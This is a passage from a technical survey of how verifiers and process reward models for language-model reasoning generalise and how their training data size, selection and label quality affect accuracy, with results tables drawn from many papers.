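Accurate labels don't guarantee that a verifier will cope with solutions unlike those it learned from. Training and use can differ in four main ways:

- The generator changes. A developer trains a verifier on one model's solutions and then uses it to check a newer model's.
- The completer is stronger or weaker than the generator. If a strong model finishes a weak model's solutions, the rollout labels record which mistakes the strong model can repair.
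- The problems change. A verifier trained on competition mathematics may have to judge harder problems, or chemistry.
- The training set is a skewed selection. Most of the solutions in PRM800K, for example, are convincing failures.

### Another model's solutions

A verifier can do well with one generator by learning patterns specific to that model's solutions. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier paired with a large generator did much better than a large verifier paired with a small generator. This may be largely because a large generator produces more correct solutions to choose from. Cobbe and colleagues also suspected that verifiers often use coarse rules of thumb to sort one generator's solutions instead of checking them thoroughly. Such rules can fail when the generator changes.

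More varied training solutions might help a verifier generalise. Cobbe and colleagues stopped training their generator after two passes through the problems. With more passes, it solved more problems on a single attempt, but it solved far fewer at least once in 100 attempts because it grew overconfident and its attempts became too alike. Li and colleagues varied the prompt instead. Drawing 20 solutions from each of five prompts, rather than 100 from one, raised majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 80.0%. Using a different prompt for every solution lowered it to 73.0%. They suggested that varied mistakes also help a verifier generalise, but these results don't test that because majority voting doesn't use a verifier.

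In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained generative verifiers to judge whole proofs, mostly of olympiad and university competition problems. Their 20,904 training examples vary in the source of the problem, the generator and the prompting method. Some prompts ask for a new proof, while others ask for a rewording of a reference proof or the missing steps of a partly hidden one. The team then removed one kind of variety at a time from the training data and tested the 8-billion-parameter verifier on 238 human-labelled proofs.

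| Training data | Share of data kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 76.8% |
| Less variety in generators | 38.7% | 74.1% |
| Less variety in problem sources | 44.0% | 72.9% |
| Less variety in prompting methods | 32.2% | 69.9% |
| None (the model before training) | | 71.6% |

The reduced sets are also much smaller, which could explain part of the loss, although the number of training steps stayed the same. Generator variety seems to matter least, but the difference between it and source variety is only about three proofs. Training with less variety in prompting methods made the verifier perform worse than it did with no training.

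Training also helped less when *ProofVerifier* tested versions of its proofs in other writing styles. The benefit fell from 5.2 points on the original test set to 3.3 for textbook style, 2.5 for research articles and 1.5 for mathematics forums. The trained verifier judged 58.2% of the forum-style proofs correctly. If that set has the original mix of 141 sound and 97 flawed proofs, approving every proof would score 59.2%.

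### Another model's completions

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much rollout labels depend on the completer. They took 1,000 solutions by a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and labelled every step twice, once with that model as the completer and once with a similarly fine-tuned Llama model. The two hard labels matched on only 79% of steps, and less often in longer solutions.

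The team also trained two verifiers on the same set of Qwen solutions, one with rollout labels from the Qwen completer and one with labels from a judge. Each verifier then picked the best of 64 solutions to MATH problems from either generator.

| Labels | Choosing among Qwen solutions | Choosing among Llama solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts by the Qwen model | 76.0% | 43.6% |
| Judge | 78.6% | 51.8% |

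Judge labels beat rollout labels by 2.6 points on the familiar generator and by 8.2 on the unfamiliar one, and the pattern was similar with 8, 16 and 32 solutions. The larger lead on the unfamiliar generator would be expected if a verifier trained on rollout labels partly learns what the Qwen model can finish. But the Llama generator was also weaker, which left more room for a good verifier to help, so the experiment doesn't settle the cause.

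### Skewed training sets

Lightman and colleagues decided against training an ORM on PRM800K alone because most of the dataset's solutions reach a wrong final answer. An ORM that rejected every solution would match 85.8% of the final-answer labels.

The team changed the proportion of right answers and also selected wrong solutions for being convincing. In such a set, the features that usually accompany a right answer may accompany a wrong one, and no simple formula can correct for that. If only the proportion had changed, a developer could correct the ORM's scores with Bayes' rule. Where half of all solutions are right, a score of 0.5 would then mean an 86% chance of being right, and the ranking would stay the same. Step labels are less affected by the selection of convincing wrong solutions, since most steps even in these solutions are correct. Lightman and colleagues added randomly sampled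 solutions to the set, but this didn't improve the ORM. In later small-scale experiments, they limited convincing wrong answers to 80% of the solutions and filled the rest with the most convincing of those that remained, right or wrong.

The *ProofVerifier* data has a less obvious skew, with the share of sound proofs varying by prompting method. GPT-5-mini's rewordings of reference proofs from one source include 1,252 sound proofs and 75 flawed ones. When DeepSeek-R1 filled in hidden steps of proofs from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, it produced 80 sound proofs and 635 flawed ones. A verifier could therefore score well in training by recognising the prompting method. Mixing many methods makes this shortcut less reliable, which might be why variety in prompting methods mattered most, though the team didn't test this.

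Even with human labels, a verifier trained on a narrow set of proofs can do poorly on others. OPC-R1-8B was trained on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs from the Open Proof Corpus. It scored 82.0% on that corpus's test, where the 8-billion-parameter ProofVerifier scored 75.7%. On the *ProofVerifier* test it scored 64.6%, below both ProofVerifier and the model that both verifiers were trained from, which scored 71.6%. ProofVerifier beat that starting model on both tests.

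### Harder problems and other subjects

Lightman and colleagues tested their large verifiers on exams released after the models' pretraining data was collected. Three were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American school pupils take for university credit, and the rest were AMC mathematics competitions. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
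|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM came first on every exam. The ORM's small overall lead over voting comes entirely from the AMC, whose questions most resemble the competition problems it was trained on. On the three AP exams together, the ORM chose a right answer for about 107 of 150 questions, compared with 116 for voting and 126 for the PRM. The ORM therefore did worse than voting on unfamiliar subjects, which the overall total does not show. The exams are short, and the two verifiers learned from different solutions as well as different labels, so the PRM's advantage may not come from step labels alone.

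Uesato and colleagues found no clear effect of the type of supervision when they moved from GSM8K to pre-algebra, the easiest subject in MATH. All their systems got 60% to 70% of the pre-algebra problems wrong. With majority voting, one generator trained by reinforcement learning with an ORM had an error rate of 17.8% on GSM8K and 64.6% on pre-algebra. When a generator fails this often, a verifier has few correct solutions to choose from, so the test measures generators more than verifiers.

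Verifiers that reason in words may do better on unfamiliar problems. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared value models, or critics, that output only an estimate of the chance of success with ones that write out their reasoning first. They trained both kinds on one set of mathematics problems and measured the mean squared error of their predictions on four sets.

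| Test problems | Distance from training, as the team judged it | Scoring critic | Generative critic | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, the training source | none | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH | mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024, a harder competition | moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | high | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's advantage was larger on all three unfamiliar sets than on familiar problems, but it didn't rise steadily with distance from the training data. Both critics made smaller errors on AIME and GPQA than on familiar problems, so distance can't be the only influence on their errors. If the generator nearly always fails on such hard questions, its chance of success is easy to predict.

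Because these critics predict success, the result may not carry over to judging whether a step is correct. The correctness of a step doesn't depend on which model wrote it, but the chance of success depends on the model generating the solution. Adding the generator's size and average success rate to the generative critic's input cut its error from 0.058 to 0.051.

Some support comes from software engineering. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to fix bugs in real software projects and found that generative verifiers consistently chose better among a model's attempts than verifiers that only output a score. Having a verifier choose among 16 attempts raised the share of test bugs their larger model fixed from 52.6% to 58.8%.

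### Retraining on fresh solutions

When a generator changes, its verifier may not need retraining on newly labelled solutions. Uesato and colleagues improved their generators over several rounds of reinforcement learning. When they started from a generator fine-tuned on worked solutions, they kept the same verifier throughout, because preliminary tests had shown, to their surprise, that retraining it made no significant difference.

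That generator may not have changed much. Without selection among samples, its error rate fell from 41.1% to 31.2% when it was trained with an ORM. For a generator that started from a few worked examples in its prompt, the rate fell from 54.3% to 31.5%. In that case they did retrain the verifier after every round, but they don't report results without retraining.

Lightman and colleagues kept their generator fixed and repeatedly retrained the small PRM that selected which solutions to label. The process was unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting verifiers were no better than those trained without the updates. They still expected some form of repeated retraining to help. Neither experiment shows whether retraining is worthwhile after a large change of generator, the case developers would most want to know about.

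### Solutions that correct their own mistakes

Reasoning models write long solutions in which they try an approach, notice a mistake and go back, so it is unclear what a step label should mean. By the usual convention, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* defines it, a partial solution that contains a mistake stays incorrect however it continues. This works for solutions that never recover from the mistake, but it also labels a solution incorrect after the model has successfully corrected it.

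Yang, He and colleagues replaced it with two rules for steps after a mistake. A step that builds on the mistake is incorrect, and a step that repairs it or starts a new, error-free approach is correct. Suppose a model makes the earlier subtraction error about the club's tickets and then notices it:

| Label source | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 − 8 = 14 | 14 × 2 = 28 | Wait, 24 − 8 is 16 | 16 × 2 = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
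| Usual convention | correct | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| New rules | correct | incorrect | incorrect | correct | correct |
| Hard rollout labels, if the completer also notices | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |

Rollout labels are least informative for long solutions, because a completer that checks its own work can recover from almost any mistake, so a wrong step can be labelled correct. Xie and colleagues developed a filter for self-correcting continuations to address this error. Rollout labelling also takes a lot of computation for such solutions. Yang, He and colleagues used roughly 23,000 A100 GPU hours to label about a million steps, with eight continuations per step.

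Three existing process reward models were tested on two sets of solutions with correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the model writing the solutions made mistakes and fixed them.

| Verifier | Accepted, no mistakes | Accepted, mistakes fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 79% | 27% |

A PRM that follows the usual convention should reject the second set, so this result may not be a failure to understand corrections. The Qwen verifier may have done best partly because it overlooks mistakes. On a separate test of individual steps, it approved 97% of the correct steps, but only 63% of the steps it approved were correct. The other two verifiers approved fewer than 40% of the correct steps.

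On that test, the team's verifier had an F1 of 0.83 for recognising correct steps, and the best of the others had 0.77. The reported figures imply that at most 61% of the steps were correct, so a verifier that approved every step would score at most 0.76. The comparison favours the team's verifier because OpenAI's o1 helped label the test by the same rules it had applied to the training data.

Applying the new rules requires a capable judge model. Annotators accepted 96.3% of o1's step judgements, but only 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's. They read the model's explanation before deciding, and rejected a judgement if either the explanation or the verdict was unreasonable.

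The rules may matter less than the number of labels they provide. With the same solutions, a verifier trained only on steps up to the first mistake chose the right answer from 64 candidates for 78.0% of MATH problems, compared with 79.2% for one trained on all steps. With extra solutions to make up for the missing labels, the first verifier also reached 79.2%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the verifier trained under the new rules got two more right.

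The verifier trained on the full dataset did work on solutions from another generator. The team gave each verifier ten solutions per AIME 2024 problem, all written by a small DeepSeek reasoning model and at most two of them correct. The full-dataset verifier picked a correct solution for 53.3% of the problems, and the best of the other verifiers did so for 36.7%. The difference is only five problems, but random choice would be expected to pick a correct solution for at most 20%.

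Models may successfully correct themselves less often than they appear to. *First Try Matters*, a 2025 study of eight reasoning models, questions whether models correct themselves mainly by re-examining a finished answer. It found that training on solutions with a lot of this re-examination helps because it makes the model's first answer right more often. If successful corrections are rare, a test made up only of solutions that recovered from a mistake could exaggerate how much such solutions matter in ordinary use.

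### Models that check their own solutions

A generator and verifier can also be too similar. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, prompted 37 models to solve problems from nine datasets and to check solutions, without training any of them as verifiers. They measured how much accuracy would rise if a generator kept trying until the verifier accepted a solution. If the generator is right with probability $a$, and the verifier accepts a share $t$ of right solutions and $f$ of wrong ones, the gain is

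$$\frac{a\,t}{a\,t+(1-a)f}-a$$

If a generator is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 95% of its right solutions and half of its wrong ones, 74% of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of 14 points. If the verifier accepts only a fifth of the wrong ones, the gain is 28 points.

Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from a verifier of another family, such as a Qwen model checking a Llama model. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong solutions it accepted. Training for reasoning made models better at checking other families' solutions but worse at checking their own. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have already caught the mistakes they can catch while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3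 and Qwen2.5.

This pattern arises partly because weaker generators have more room to improve. A generator that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, and when a strong model checks solutions from other families, many of the generators are weaker than it is. Weaker models also make more obvious mistakes. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked one another's solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and all three found errors most easily in those by Claude, the weakest of them.

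In two studies of questions about medical images, differences in how hard each model's answers were to judge did not fully explain why verifiers did worse on their own answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) looked only at wrong answers and adjusted for differences between verifiers, generators and datasets. All six verifiers were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. In *PROVE* (2026), each of four models was worst at judging its own answers. If one model's answers were just the hardest to judge, all four should have done worst on that model's answers. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to long mathematical solutions.

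In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), review by a lightweight second model was no better than ordinary self-review, with F1 scores of 27.0% and 27.1%. The strongest outside reviewer reached 32.3%, so a reviewer's ability may matter more than its independence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among several models beat a single model acting as verifier on all seven benchmarks, but the panel also used more models on each problem.

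All of these verifiers relied on prompting or agreement. Training can teach a verifier about its own generator's mistakes, so starting from the same model as the generator need not be a disadvantage. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained two copies of one 7-billion-parameter model, one to write programs and the other to predict what programs output. Using the second copy to choose among the first copy's programs worked better than giving both jobs to a single model, which the paper attributes partly to the limited capacity of small models.

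## How much annotated data improves a verifier

More training data usually makes a better verifier, but papers count data in different units. Suppose a developer takes 1,000 problems, samples 10 solutions to each, and labels all 6 steps of every solution by sampling 8 continuations per step. This produces 10,000 solutions, 60,000 step labels and 480,000 continuations. Doubling any of these numbers roughly doubles the labelling work, but each improves the training data differently. New problems add new mathematics, while extra solutions to the same problems mostly add new mistakes. Labelling more of the steps shows more exactly where solutions fail. Extra continuations add no training examples and only make the estimate of the completer's chance of success more precise. Nearly all the experiments on data size vary the number of problems or solutions.

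### More problems

Cobbe and colleagues kept 100 solutions per problem and varied the number of GSM8K problems. With few problems, using a verifier to choose among 100 solutions was no better than taking a single answer from a fine-tuned generator. With more problems, using the verifier was much better. They attribute the weak results on small datasets to the verifier memorising answers. With 500 problems, it has 50,000 labels but only 500 right answers to memorise, and it can do that before it learns to recognise sound reasoning.

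The same labels produced a better verifier when it was trained to predict the outcome after every token (a word or part of a word) than when it gave one score at the end. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first but kept improving, while the other soon overfitted. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that judging the whole text discourages memorising the answer.

Their 175-billion-parameter verifier needed fewer training problems than their 6-billion-parameter one to outperform fine-tuning. Each verifier worked with a generator of its own size, so the advantage may come partly from the generator. The larger pair also had only one training run.

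Li and colleagues reported in 2022 that a verifier needs little training data. When they cut their training questions from 1,000 to 250, accuracy on GSM8K fell by only about 2 points. However, they measured accuracy after voting weighted by verifier scores, and the voting contributed more to it than the scores did.

| Generator | Majority voting | Verifier alone | Voting weighted by the verifier |
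|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3% | 27.0% | 30.6% |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3% | 62.7% | 68.9% |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0% | 65.9% | 82.3% |

The data-reduction test used code-davinci-002, where the verifier added only 2.3 points to plain voting, so a loss of about 2 points erased most of the verifier's benefit. Running the same test with text-davinci-002, where the verifier added 7.6 points, would have shown more about how much data it needs.

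The experiment in *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) has the same difficulty in a milder form. Li and Zhu trained a verifier of about 2 million parameters that takes as input the generator's internal activations at the end of each step instead of the text. It learns to score solutions with right answers above solutions to the same problem with wrong answers. They sampled 64 solutions per problem from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and varied the number of problems.

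| Training problems | Best-of-8 accuracy | Chance of scoring a right solution above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 25 | 83.4% | 61.2% |
| GSM8K, 500 | 86.2% | 71.6% |
| MATH, 10 | 75.5% | 52.8% |
| MATH, 125 | 77.8% | 59.6% |

On both datasets, each doubling of the number of problems added about 0.6 points of accuracy. Most of the accuracy comes from the generator, so this gain is larger relative to the verifier's own contribution. A small text-reading verifier in the same paper ranked GSM8K solutions almost at random, with a 51.9% chance of putting the right one first, and still reached 82.2% accuracy. Above that baseline, the verifier's contribution grew from about 1 point with 25 problems to 4 points with 500. The number of useful problems is smaller than the number listed, because a problem whose 64 solutions are all right or all wrong offers nothing to rank.

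In software engineering, Tao and colleagues trained one verifier on 6,000 attempts to fix bugs and another on 18,000. Each verifier then chose among 16 attempts by an 8-billion-parameter model. The choices of the first verifier fixed 47.6% of the bugs and those of the second fixed 49.6%, compared with 42.2% for a single attempt. The gap between the verifiers widened as the number of candidates grew, perhaps because a larger pool contains more wrong attempts that look right. The smaller training set probably covers fewer bugs as well as fewer attempts, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered.

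### More solutions to the same problems

In their small-scale comparison of labels, Lightman and colleagues varied the number of solutions per problem from 1 to 200. They explain the advantage of step labels by the little information that final-answer labels provide on hard problems. Most solutions to such problems contain an error somewhere, so learning that another one is wrong adds little.

If 95% of the solutions to a problem are wrong, the label "wrong" carries $-\log_2 0.95$, or about 0.07 bits of information. If the first mistake is equally likely to be at any of ten steps, a label that locates it carries another $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. The difference is smaller on an easy problem, because the label "wrong" is more informative and the solutions are usually shorter.

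Lightman and colleagues did not establish how many distinct problems a verifier needs. A developer with a fixed budget therefore can't use their curves to decide whether to label 200 solutions to each of 1,000 problems or 20 solutions to each of 10,000. The memorisation that Cobbe and colleagues describe is a reason to prefer more problems, at least for final-answer labels.

Uesato and colleagues used human labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, about three per problem. They chose only problems on which the generator's majority answer was wrong. The resulting PRM beat the ORM by only 0.7 points, but a test with so few labels doesn't show how much a larger human-labelled set would have added.

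### Choosing which solutions to label

In active learning, the current model helps choose which examples to label. Lightman and colleagues tested this by training a small verifier, the selector, on one labelled solution per problem. The selector then scored 1,000 new solutions to each problem. From these they picked the mix described earlier, in which 80% of the solutions score highly but reach a wrong answer. Such solutions are informative because the selector must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. Their large PRM labelled the chosen solutions, and they trained a new verifier on those labels.

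They fitted one straight line to the results with selection and another to the results without it, and estimated from the slopes that selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. But a ratio of slopes equals a ratio of data only if accuracy rises in proportion to the number of solutions. Over a range as wide as 1 to 200, researchers usually plot accuracy against the logarithm of that number. On such a plot, a constant 2.6-fold saving only shifts the line sideways, and a steeper line means that the saving grows with the size of the set. The 2.6 is best read as a rough average over the sizes they tried.

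At 200 solutions per problem, the verifier did slightly worse than the fitted line predicted. Lightman and colleagues think the selected solutions lacked variety, since 200 is a fifth of the 1,000 samples in the pool. On an easy problem, those samples may not include the 160 wrong answers that the selection rule requires.

The method reduces the number of labels needed, but a developer still has to sample 1,000 solutions per problem, check their answers and score them all. This is worthwhile when people do the labelling, but less so when a cheap judge model does.

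Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, developed a method that needs no final answers. Their PRM has several output layers, called heads, on top of one shared model. Each head scores every step. Let $\mu$ be the average of the scores for a step and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The method sends a solution to the judge if any step, up to the first one the PRM thinks is wrong, satisfies

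$$\max(\mu,\,1-\mu)<0.95\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sigma>0.005$$

The first condition catches steps on which the PRM as a whole is uncertain, and the second catches steps on which the heads' scores differ. These thresholds are strict. If three heads score a step 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98, all three scores indicate that the step is sound, but their standard deviation of 0.008 is still enough to send the solution to the judge.

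Duan and colleagues tested this on 100,000 solutions, with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model as the judge. Training on all the labels gave an F1 of 67.3 on ProcessBench. Training on a selected half of the labels gave the same score, 3.3 points higher than training on a random half. Selecting 62.5% of the labels raised the score to 68.0. Using both conditions worked better than using either alone, and performance rose with the number of heads up to about 32.

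Labelling costs probably fall by less than half. Duan and colleagues counted labelled solutions, but the judge writes more when a problem is harder, and uncertain solutions are likely to come from harder problems. A long solution also has more steps that could trigger selection. They chose the thresholds using results on ProcessBench, the benchmark they report, so the headline figure is somewhat optimistic. Most of the other thresholds they tried also beat random selection, so the advantage doesn't depend on that choice.

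### Choosing from data that already has labels

Li, Huang and colleagues studied selection after labelling. Their dataset of problems with images has 565,096 solutions with rollout labels, and they asked how many of these a verifier needs. They score each solution by

$$\bigl(p(1-p)+0.05\bigr)\,R$$

where $p$ is the share of its steps with a positive label and $R$ is the average success rate of the continuations from those steps. A six-step solution with three positive steps and an average success rate of 60% scores 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18. If all six steps are positive and 95% of continuations succeed, the score is only 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05. A solution with three positive steps that each succeeded once in 16 tries scores 0.02. The rule therefore favours solutions with both sound and faulty steps, provided that the positive labels don't rest on one lucky continuation.

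The table shows F1 on a human-labelled benchmark for two verifiers, one based on an InternVL model and one on a Qwen model.

| Share of solutions used | InternVL, random | InternVL, chosen | Qwen, random | Qwen, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 52.3 | | 49.7 | |
| 5% | 63.3 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 64.4 |
| 10% | 62.9 | 65.5 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| 15% | 63.3 | 65.0 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| 25% | 63.4 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
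| 50% | 64.0 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| 100% | 65.1 | | 65.6 | |

A selected 10% of the data was enough for InternVL to match the full set, and a selected 25% was enough for Qwen. A random 5% gave InternVL 86% of the full set's improvement. Qwen's low score with a random 5% may reflect too few training updates rather than too little data, because each verifier saw its data once and the smallest sets allowed only 55 updates. To separate the two effects, the team trained InternVL for four passes over a random 25%, which matched the number of updates on the full set. The full set still gave moderately better results.

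Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that noisy labels limit training more than a lack of data does. They argue that one part of a verifier's remaining error shrinks with the number of examples and another with the number of updates. Noise enlarges the second part, so adding examples to an already large set does little to reduce the error.

A simpler explanation is that the rule mostly discards solutions in which every step is labelled positive, and a verifier learns little from hundreds of thousands of those. Only 3.57% of the dataset's steps have a negative label, and only 7.67% of its solutions, about 43,000, contain both positive and negative labels. The rule keeps a tenth of the dataset, or 56,000 solutions, which leaves room for nearly all of the mixed ones.

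The team's own comparison, which used a quarter of the data and the InternVL model, fits this explanation. Choosing mainly for mixed labels gave an F1 of 64.7, compared with 63.4 for a random quarter and 65.5 for the full rule. Choosing only for reliable positive labels gave 62.8, which is worse than random. Mixed labels account for most of the gain. The remaining 0.8 points could be noise, since the random subsets' scores showed drops of half a point or more as the subsets grew.

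In best-of-16 selection, the verifier trained on the chosen quarter beat the one trained on everything by 0.7 to 2.0 points on all four benchmarks. This makes it more likely that discarding data did no harm. But the method saves only training time, because its score depends on the labels. The developer must first generate 16 continuations from every step of every solution, including the 90% that end up unused. Active learning avoids this extra work because it selects data before labelling.

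### Generative verifiers with few labels

Generative verifiers have been trained with the fewest labels. Khalifa and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter verifier on their 1,000 filtered checks, which required only about 8,000 human step labels. They also trained a scoring PRM from the same base model on all of PRM800K, which they count as 712,000 step labels on 98,000 solutions. The generative verifier scored up to 8 points higher than the scoring PRM on ProcessBench. Outside mathematics, it scored 8 points higher on physics questions and 4.5 points higher on programming problems.

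The scoring PRM had to learn from the labels how to tell sound steps from faulty ones, whereas the generative verifier started from a reasoning model that could already check mathematics but often failed to deliver a usable verdict. Before training, such models tended to solve the problem from scratch, repeat themselves or reach the length limit. The 14-billion-parameter model's wrong checks were concentrated at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens, while most accurate ones took fewer than 3,000.

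After training on the 1,000 checks, most of the models finished more often and gave their verdict in the required form. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 points of F1. It is unlikely to have learned that much mathematics from a thousand examples, so most of the gain probably came from learning to complete the task.

The generative verifier also takes more compute to run, because it writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens about each solution, while the scoring PRM reads the solution once. A developer who needs to judge millions of solutions may spend less by buying more labels once than by running a long check on every solution. The generative verifier's small label count also excludes the work of a larger, 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which wrote the 1,000 checks.

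### What a clean label is worth in noisy ones

A developer with a fixed budget can buy a few careful labels or more cheap, noisy ones. If errors are random, noisy labels can in theory replace careful ones at a constant ratio, such as the 2.4 to 1 worked out earlier for error rates of 5% and 30%. No constant ratio exists when errors follow a pattern, because the noisy labels leave an error that more data can't remove.

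Suppose a verifier's error with $n$ clean labels exceeds the lowest possible error by $1/\sqrt n$, and with $m$ noisy labels by $0.02+1/\sqrt m$. These numbers are invented, but the form follows the theory for patterned errors. Setting the two equal gives

$$m=\frac{1}{\left(1/\sqrt n-0.02\right)^2}$$

| Clean labels | Noisy labels needed to match them | Noisy labels per clean label |
|---|---|---|
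| 100 | 156 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 1,111 | 2.8 |
| 1,600 | 40,000 | 25 |
| 2,500 or more | no number is enough | |

The noisy labels are nearly as good as clean ones for training a rough verifier, but useless for reaching high accuracy. The number of noisy labels needed to match one clean label therefore depends on the target accuracy, and measuring it requires results at several dataset sizes for both kinds of label.

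Many published comparisons seem to give a rate but don't meet that condition. Uesato and colleagues' two training sets contain 438 final-answer labels for each human-labelled solution, but this ratio isn't an exchange rate between them, because the PRM started from the ORM's weights. The comparison instead shows what a few human labels add to many final-answer labels.

The ratio of 89 to 1 suggested by Khalifa and colleagues' numbers reflects a change in the type of verifier. It doesn't measure the effect of label noise, because both of their verifiers used human labels from the same dataset. The Qwen team got better results from training on human labels than on a set of judge labels more than three times as large, but the two sets covered different solutions.

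It is also hard to compare how many tokens different projects generated to label their data. Duan and colleagues filtered more than a million unlabelled solutions, kept about 60% of them for labelling, and trained a verifier that scored 75.0 on ProcessBench. They estimate that labelling their data took 6% as many generated tokens as labelling the data for a Qwen verifier that scored 1.5 points lower. The Qwen training data isn't public, so they estimated the Qwen token count from statistics of their own data. The two projects also labelled different solutions by different procedures, and the 6% reflects all of these differences together.

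Extra computing can also be used to improve labels rather than add more. In the *ScalePRM* experiment, the step-by-step vote over sixteen checks raised F1 by 3.6 points without enlarging the training set. In Duan and colleagues' experiment, training on all 100,000 labelled solutions instead of a random 50,000 raised F1 by 3.3 points. The gains are similar, although checking each solution sixteen times takes far more computing than doubling the number of solutions and checking each once. But the two teams used different judges and different kinds of verifier, and the first doubling of a small dataset may help more than a later one. A fair test would compare the two approaches on one pool of solutions, using the same amount of computing for each.

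Lightman and colleagues' small-scale experiment comes closest to measuring an exchange rate, because it changes only the labels and does so at several dataset sizes. The rate would be how many solutions with final-answer labels are needed to match a given number with single labels from the large PRM, but they don't report this. Even that rate would compare final-answer labels with another model's judgement rather than a person's.

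Guo's ratio of 4.8 to 1 on MATH applies to a stated accuracy, but it measures the value of detailed labels rather than accurate ones. Solutions averaged 14.3 steps, so about five final-answer labels had the same effect as up to 14 step labels. Where a program can check the answers, those five labels require almost nothing beyond generating the solutions.

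## Correcting labels with a second judge or a proof checker

When label errors follow a pattern, collecting more labels in the same way repeats the errors. Developers therefore add a different source of information, such as a second labelling procedure, another model, a sample of human judgements or a program that checks proofs. Most of these methods keep a label only if two sources agree on it, so they don't remove errors that both sources make.

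### What agreement is worth

Suppose two judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of solutions, and the only possible verdicts are "correct" and "incorrect". If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the solutions and both are wrong on 4%. They agree on 68%, so about 6% of the agreed labels (4 out of 68) are wrong. If they always err on the same solutions, they agree on everything and 20% of the agreed labels are wrong, the same as with one judge.

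Let $e$ be each judge's error rate and $c$ the share of one judge's errors that the other repeats. The error rate among the agreed labels is

$$\frac{ec}{1-2e+2ec}$$

With $e=20\%$, this gives:

| Share of errors repeated | Solutions on which the judges agree | Agreed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 68% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 80% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 92% | 17.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |

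A high rate of agreement is therefore a bad sign when a developer already knows that both judges are often wrong.

When two judges agree on the location of the first mistake, that is stronger evidence than agreement on whether the solution is correct, because there are more ways to be wrong. A judge of a ten-step solution can name any of the ten steps or none. If each judge is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the ten wrong verdicts, only 0.6% of the agreed labels are wrong. Real errors aren't spread evenly, though. Judges most often err by missing a mistake altogether, and two lenient judges will agree that a flawed solution is correct.

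Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had three Anthropic models and one OpenAI model label every step of 200 proofs. Each model mislabelled at least one step in 20% to 28% of the proofs. If their errors were independent, all four models would be expected to make an error on the same proof less than once, but they did so on 26 proofs. Some of the 26 may instead reflect errors in the reference labels, which came from an automatic procedure.

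### Rollouts checked by a judge

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team combined rollout labels with judge labels by what they call consensus filtering. They kept a solution only if the rollouts and their 72-billion-parameter judge put the first mistake at the same step, or both found none. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived. (Xie and colleagues also combined the two sources, but used the judge to correct rollout labels rather than to discard solutions.)

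The filter works because rollouts and judges tend to err in different ways. If a solution ends in a wrong answer, continuations from its last step will almost never reach the right one, so the rollouts mark some step as wrong. If the judge overlooked the mistake, the two labels disagree and the filter discards the solution, which removes many of the judge's lenient verdicts. Rollouts can also mark a sound step as wrong when the problem is hard and the completer fails to solve it from there. The judge usually accepts such a step, so the filter discards that solution too.

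On ProcessBench, a verifier trained on the surviving solutions did about as well as one trained on judge labels for all 860,000 solutions (F1 of 46.5) and clearly better than one trained on rollout labels for the full set (40.1). The three verifiers did almost equally well in best-of-8 selection.

This comparison lacks a verifier trained on a random 40% of the judge-labelled solutions. If that verifier had also scored about 46, the rollouts would have contributed nothing. In Duan and colleagues' experiment, training on a random half of the labels lowered the score by 3.3 points, so the filter probably added something, but the Qwen results don't show how much.

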